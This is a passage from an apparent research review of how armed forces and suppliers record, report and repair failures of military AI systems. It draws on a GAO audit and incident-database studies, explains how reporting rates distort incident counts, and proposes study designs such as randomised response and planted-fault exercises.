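They also left out most of the question of how well people supervise AI agents, because answering it requires experiments with people. They list it as a priority for future research. *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (2024) describes "fundamental gaps" in predicting how people will behave with even simple systems.

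### What an audit found

Auditors have looked more closely at how the Pentagon uses its experience. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) is based on an 18-month audit of 13 AI purchases at four federal agencies, in which auditors read 44 contracts and agreements and interviewed officials. The four Department of Defense purchases were an Air Force chatbot, targeting software for an Army combat vehicle, an Army project for AI infrastructure and testing, and Maven.

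Officials at all four agencies said they did not systematically write down lessons from buying AI, because no policy required it. The auditors read the policies and confirmed that none did. The Department of Defense accepted a recommendation to require it.

Individual programmes have learned from experience. Maven's officials, for example, found that their early contracts were too vague to hold suppliers to their weekly deliverables, so they are adding performance requirements to later ones. To learn from this, another office would have to know whom to ask.

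The audit's clearest example of an unrecorded failure comes from a civilian agency, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which used a model to assess disaster damage from aerial photographs. Staff told the supplier that the model had difficulty distinguishing between types of dwelling, but they did not document the problem, so colleagues using the same contract elsewhere in the country might have had to discover it again.

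GAO chose the 13 purchases for their variety, so its findings can't be generalised to all military AI. The audit also examined lessons about purchasing rather than failure reports, so if a programme kept excellent deficiency reports but its buying office recorded no lessons, the audit would not have shown that the reports existed. An earlier GAO audit obtained information from 13 companies about how they buy AI, not how they record faults in what they sell to armed forces.

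### What researchers have asked suppliers

The largest survey of suppliers is about attracting AI firms to national security work, not about failures of AI systems. For a doctorate in law, Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, invited 370 US-based AI firms to take a 73-question survey, and 111 completed it. Most respondents were senior managers. He then interviewed some of them about why firms do or don't want to work for the Pentagon. He concluded that firms find it an attractive customer despite its contracting rules.

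The survey asked how much firms value contact with the people who use their products. This seems to be the closest it came to asking about failure handling, and a firm can value such contact without recording users' complaints. Bowne also asked his interviewees not to discuss confidential or proprietary information, which was sensible for a thesis on contracts but would exclude most of what a researcher would want to know about a supplier's faults. The response rate suggests that a study of fault records is feasible, since 30 percent of firms answered a long questionnaire from a doctoral student.

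Lugo and Davis studied a hypothetical targeting programme and did not interview anyone. Of the five areas rated, only testing had explicit Pentagon guidance. One of the two made all the ratings because he knew more about defence purchasing, so readers cannot tell whether another expert would have agreed.

Their most relevant finding is that, under the present guidance, a programme might be unable to tell whether a targeting failure came from an attack on the code, poisoned training data, a compromised model or an untrusted component. They also cite a 2026 case study of software failures at a national space research centre as evidence that failures recur when lessons stay informal. Researchers could do a similar case study in a defence programme office.

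### The Software Engineering Institute's work

The Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University funded by the Department of War, has worked on what a record of an AI incident should contain. Turri and Dzombak (2023), in *Why We Need to Know More*, studied how public databases document incidents, and a poster of the study compares the fields in three of them. The AI Incident Database has fields for the dates on which an incident began and ended, but the AIAAIC Repository and Where in the World is AI? give only the year. An engineer who knows only the year of an incident can't match it to a software version.

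*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) cites this work among others that criticize press reports, the databases' main source, for giving developers too little information to avoid repeating a mistake. It adds that the databases cover many industries and have no equivalent of aviation's accident investigators.

In *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, Turri (2026) told a government workshop in May why AI incidents are hard to understand. A system's behaviour depends heavily on where people use it. Faults can enter at many points in its life, including during the response to an earlier incident. The cause is also difficult to work out from what the system visibly did. She suggested a compulsory federal repository, a channel for anonymous reports, and a register of AI systems that officials would set up before any incidents occurred and link to later ones.

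The slides make proposals and contain no data on how defence programmes log failures. The register would still help researchers estimate the share of systems that have incidents, because it would also list systems that had none, but it would not show how often people used each system.

None of the studies described so far followed reported AI failures in an armed force from the first complaint to a verified repair.

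### What each kind of evidence is good for

Most of what outsiders know about military AI failures therefore comes from less direct sources, which have different weaknesses.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and manuals | What people should do | Whether they do it |
| Accident inquiries | How one failure developed, often minute by minute | How common such failures are |
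| Press reports | Events that officials preferred not to announce | Events that nobody leaked |
| Public databases | What kinds of failure become known | Failures per use, because nobody counts the uses |
| Experiments | Whether a change in advice or display alters people's choices | How a tired crew behaves after months with the system |
| Audits | Whether records exist and are complete | Failures that nobody recorded |
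| Interviews | Reasons, habits and unwritten workarounds | How widespread they are, unless the sample is representative |

Agreement between two kinds of evidence is useful only if they are independent. For example, if operators say in interviews that they skip a form and auditors find it blank in most records, each finding supports the other.

Accident inquiries can mislead about causes because investigators look only at events that ended badly. Suppose they find that crews accepted the computer's answer without checking it in nine accidents out of ten. If crews also skip the check on nine out of ten uneventful flights, skipping it is no more common before an accident than at other times. It may still have been a mistake, but the inquiries alone can't show that it raised the risk. Ding's cases have this limitation. The experiments by Horowitz and Kahn avoid it by assigning the conditions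 at random, but they use an artificial task.

### How honest reporting can look like danger

Incident counts are misleading if some organisations report more of their failures than others. The figures here are invented examples for two forces that fly the same number of drone missions.

| | Force A | Force B |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flights with an AI failure | 200 | 400 |
| Share of failures that crews report | 60% | 10% |
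| Reports | 120 | 40 |

Force B's drones fail twice as often, but Force A files three times as many reports. A minister who sees only the last row will think Force A has the worse drones, and may ask its commander to explain. The commander can bring the figure down fastest by discouraging reports.

The number of reports is the product of three things:

reports = flights × failure rate × share reported

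Knowing the number of flights does not solve this, because the number of failures and the share reported are both still unknown. Force B's 40 reports could mean 400 failures with one in ten reported, or 40 failures with every one reported. The same problem arises when one force compares its reports from two years, as it does with the reports that pilots send to NASA. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from the think tank CSET, warns of a related problem in civil life, where separate rules for each state or industry might produce data too uneven for statistical analysis.

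An independent sample can separate how often drones fail from how often crews report the failures. Suppose reviewers watch the recordings of 1,000 randomly chosen flights from each force, whether or not anyone reported a problem. They find 20 failures in Force A, of which crews had reported 12, and 40 in Force B, of which crews had reported 4. The failure rates are then 2 and 4 percent, and the shares reported are 60 and 10 percent. If the drones were equally reliable, a difference in failure rates this large would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time.

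At an hour per recording, the review would take one person about a year. It also works only for failures that a reviewer can recognise on a recording, and only if lost drones sent their recordings back before they crashed.

### Why there are so few studies

Secrecy makes failures of military AI systems hard to study directly. It also makes published studies harder to check, because a researcher with a security clearance may be allowed to publish her conclusions but not the records behind them.

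Commercial rights can keep researchers from getting data even when nothing is classified. FEMA officials told GAO that they could not share their model's outputs with other federal and state bodies because the contract didn't give them the rights to do so. An office in that position probably couldn't give the outputs to a university either. Maven officials held a two-day meeting about data rights and still wanted more training afterwards.

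Programme managers also have little to gain from allowing a study. It takes up their staff's time and may give critics in Congress something to quote, while most of the benefit goes to other programmes. A manager who refuses access will seldom have to explain why.

AI systems can also change or be retired while they are being studied. GAO worked on its audit from October 2024 to April 2026, and by February 2026 the Department of Homeland Security had retired two of the four systems it had contributed to the sample. AI agents with a memory are even harder to study. Richard and colleagues point out that what an agent retains can change its behaviour without any update. A researcher who compares crews in March and June may therefore find the same version number on both dates and wrongly believe that they used the same system.

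Lugo and Davis give similar reasons for using an invented programme. They say studies of real programmes take a long time, depend on internal documents and staff from several of them, and produce results that reflect local habits as well as the rules.

### Studies that armed forces could allow

Researchers with security clearances could, for example, draw 200 AI deficiency reports at random from those filed two years earlier and count how many had led to a verified repair. If 90 had, the estimated repair rate would be 45 percent, give or take about 7 points. Such access has some precedent, since GAO chose its four defence cases with the help of a classified list of more than 200 AI activities.

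The researchers would publish only the percentages. *When Failures Travel*, a preliminary analysis of open research rather than military records, argues that openly published accounts of failed models can make it easier for armed forces to reuse civilian research. An enemy could likewise learn from a detailed account of a weapon's failures, but would learn much less from a repair rate. The armed force would have to review the text for secrets, so it and the researchers should agree beforehand which figures will appear. Otherwise the force could approve the flattering ones and withhold the rest.

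Such a study would miss failures that nobody reported, so researchers would also have to ask people about them. Removing names from the answers may not reassure an engineer at a firm with six employees. A method called randomised response protects her better. She is asked whether her firm has ever kept a known fault from a military customer, and she rolls a die that nobody else can see. If it shows one she says yes, if it shows six she says no, and otherwise she tells the truth. A yes therefore proves nothing about her firm, but researchers can still estimate the total:

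share who say yes = 1/6 + 4/6 × true share

If 41 of 111 respondents said yes, the estimated true share would be about 30 percent. Protecting respondents with the die makes the estimate less precise, and with so few respondents the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 17 to 44 percent. The estimate also assumes that people answer as the die instructs and that the firms that reply are like those that don't.

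Exercises with planted faults could show whether failures go unnoticed, unreported or unrepaired. Trainers might insert 40 wrong labels into a month of exercises without live weapons, and researchers would track each one. Suppose crews notice 32 and report 12, and engineers trace 9 to their cause and repair 7. The largest drop is between noticing and reporting, so a simpler reporting form would probably help more than a clearer display. Researchers would have to interview crews soon afterwards to count the faults they noticed, and compare their answers with the recordings, since people may claim to have seen more than they did.

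Planted faults would also help interpret approval rates. Richard and colleagues want armed forces to measure how often operators reject an AI system's recommendations and record why. If operators approve 99 percent of recommendations, the system may be excellent or they may have stopped checking. If they also approve most of the planted faults, they have probably stopped checking. Crews would need to know that these tests happen and that nobody will be punished for failing one, but not when to expect them.

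If a force introduces a new reporting form in stages, researchers can fairly compare units that have the form with units that don't yet. Of 20 drone units, ten chosen at random could get the form in March and the other ten in September. Suppose monthly reports in the first group rise from 40 to 100 by May, while those in the second rise from 40 to 60 because better weather means more flying. The form then accounts for about 40 of the first group's 60 extra reports. Researchers who looked only at the first group would wrongly attribute all 60 to the form.

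A software update in April could still spoil the comparison if only some units received it. Richard and colleagues describe how engineers can detect such a change by keeping a frozen copy of the approved system and regularly running a sample of real inputs through both it and the version in use. If the outputs begin to differ, researchers can allow for the change before they draw conclusions about the crews. Researchers should also count verified repairs in each group, since 40 extra reports a month would be of little use if they all described a fault engineers already knew about.
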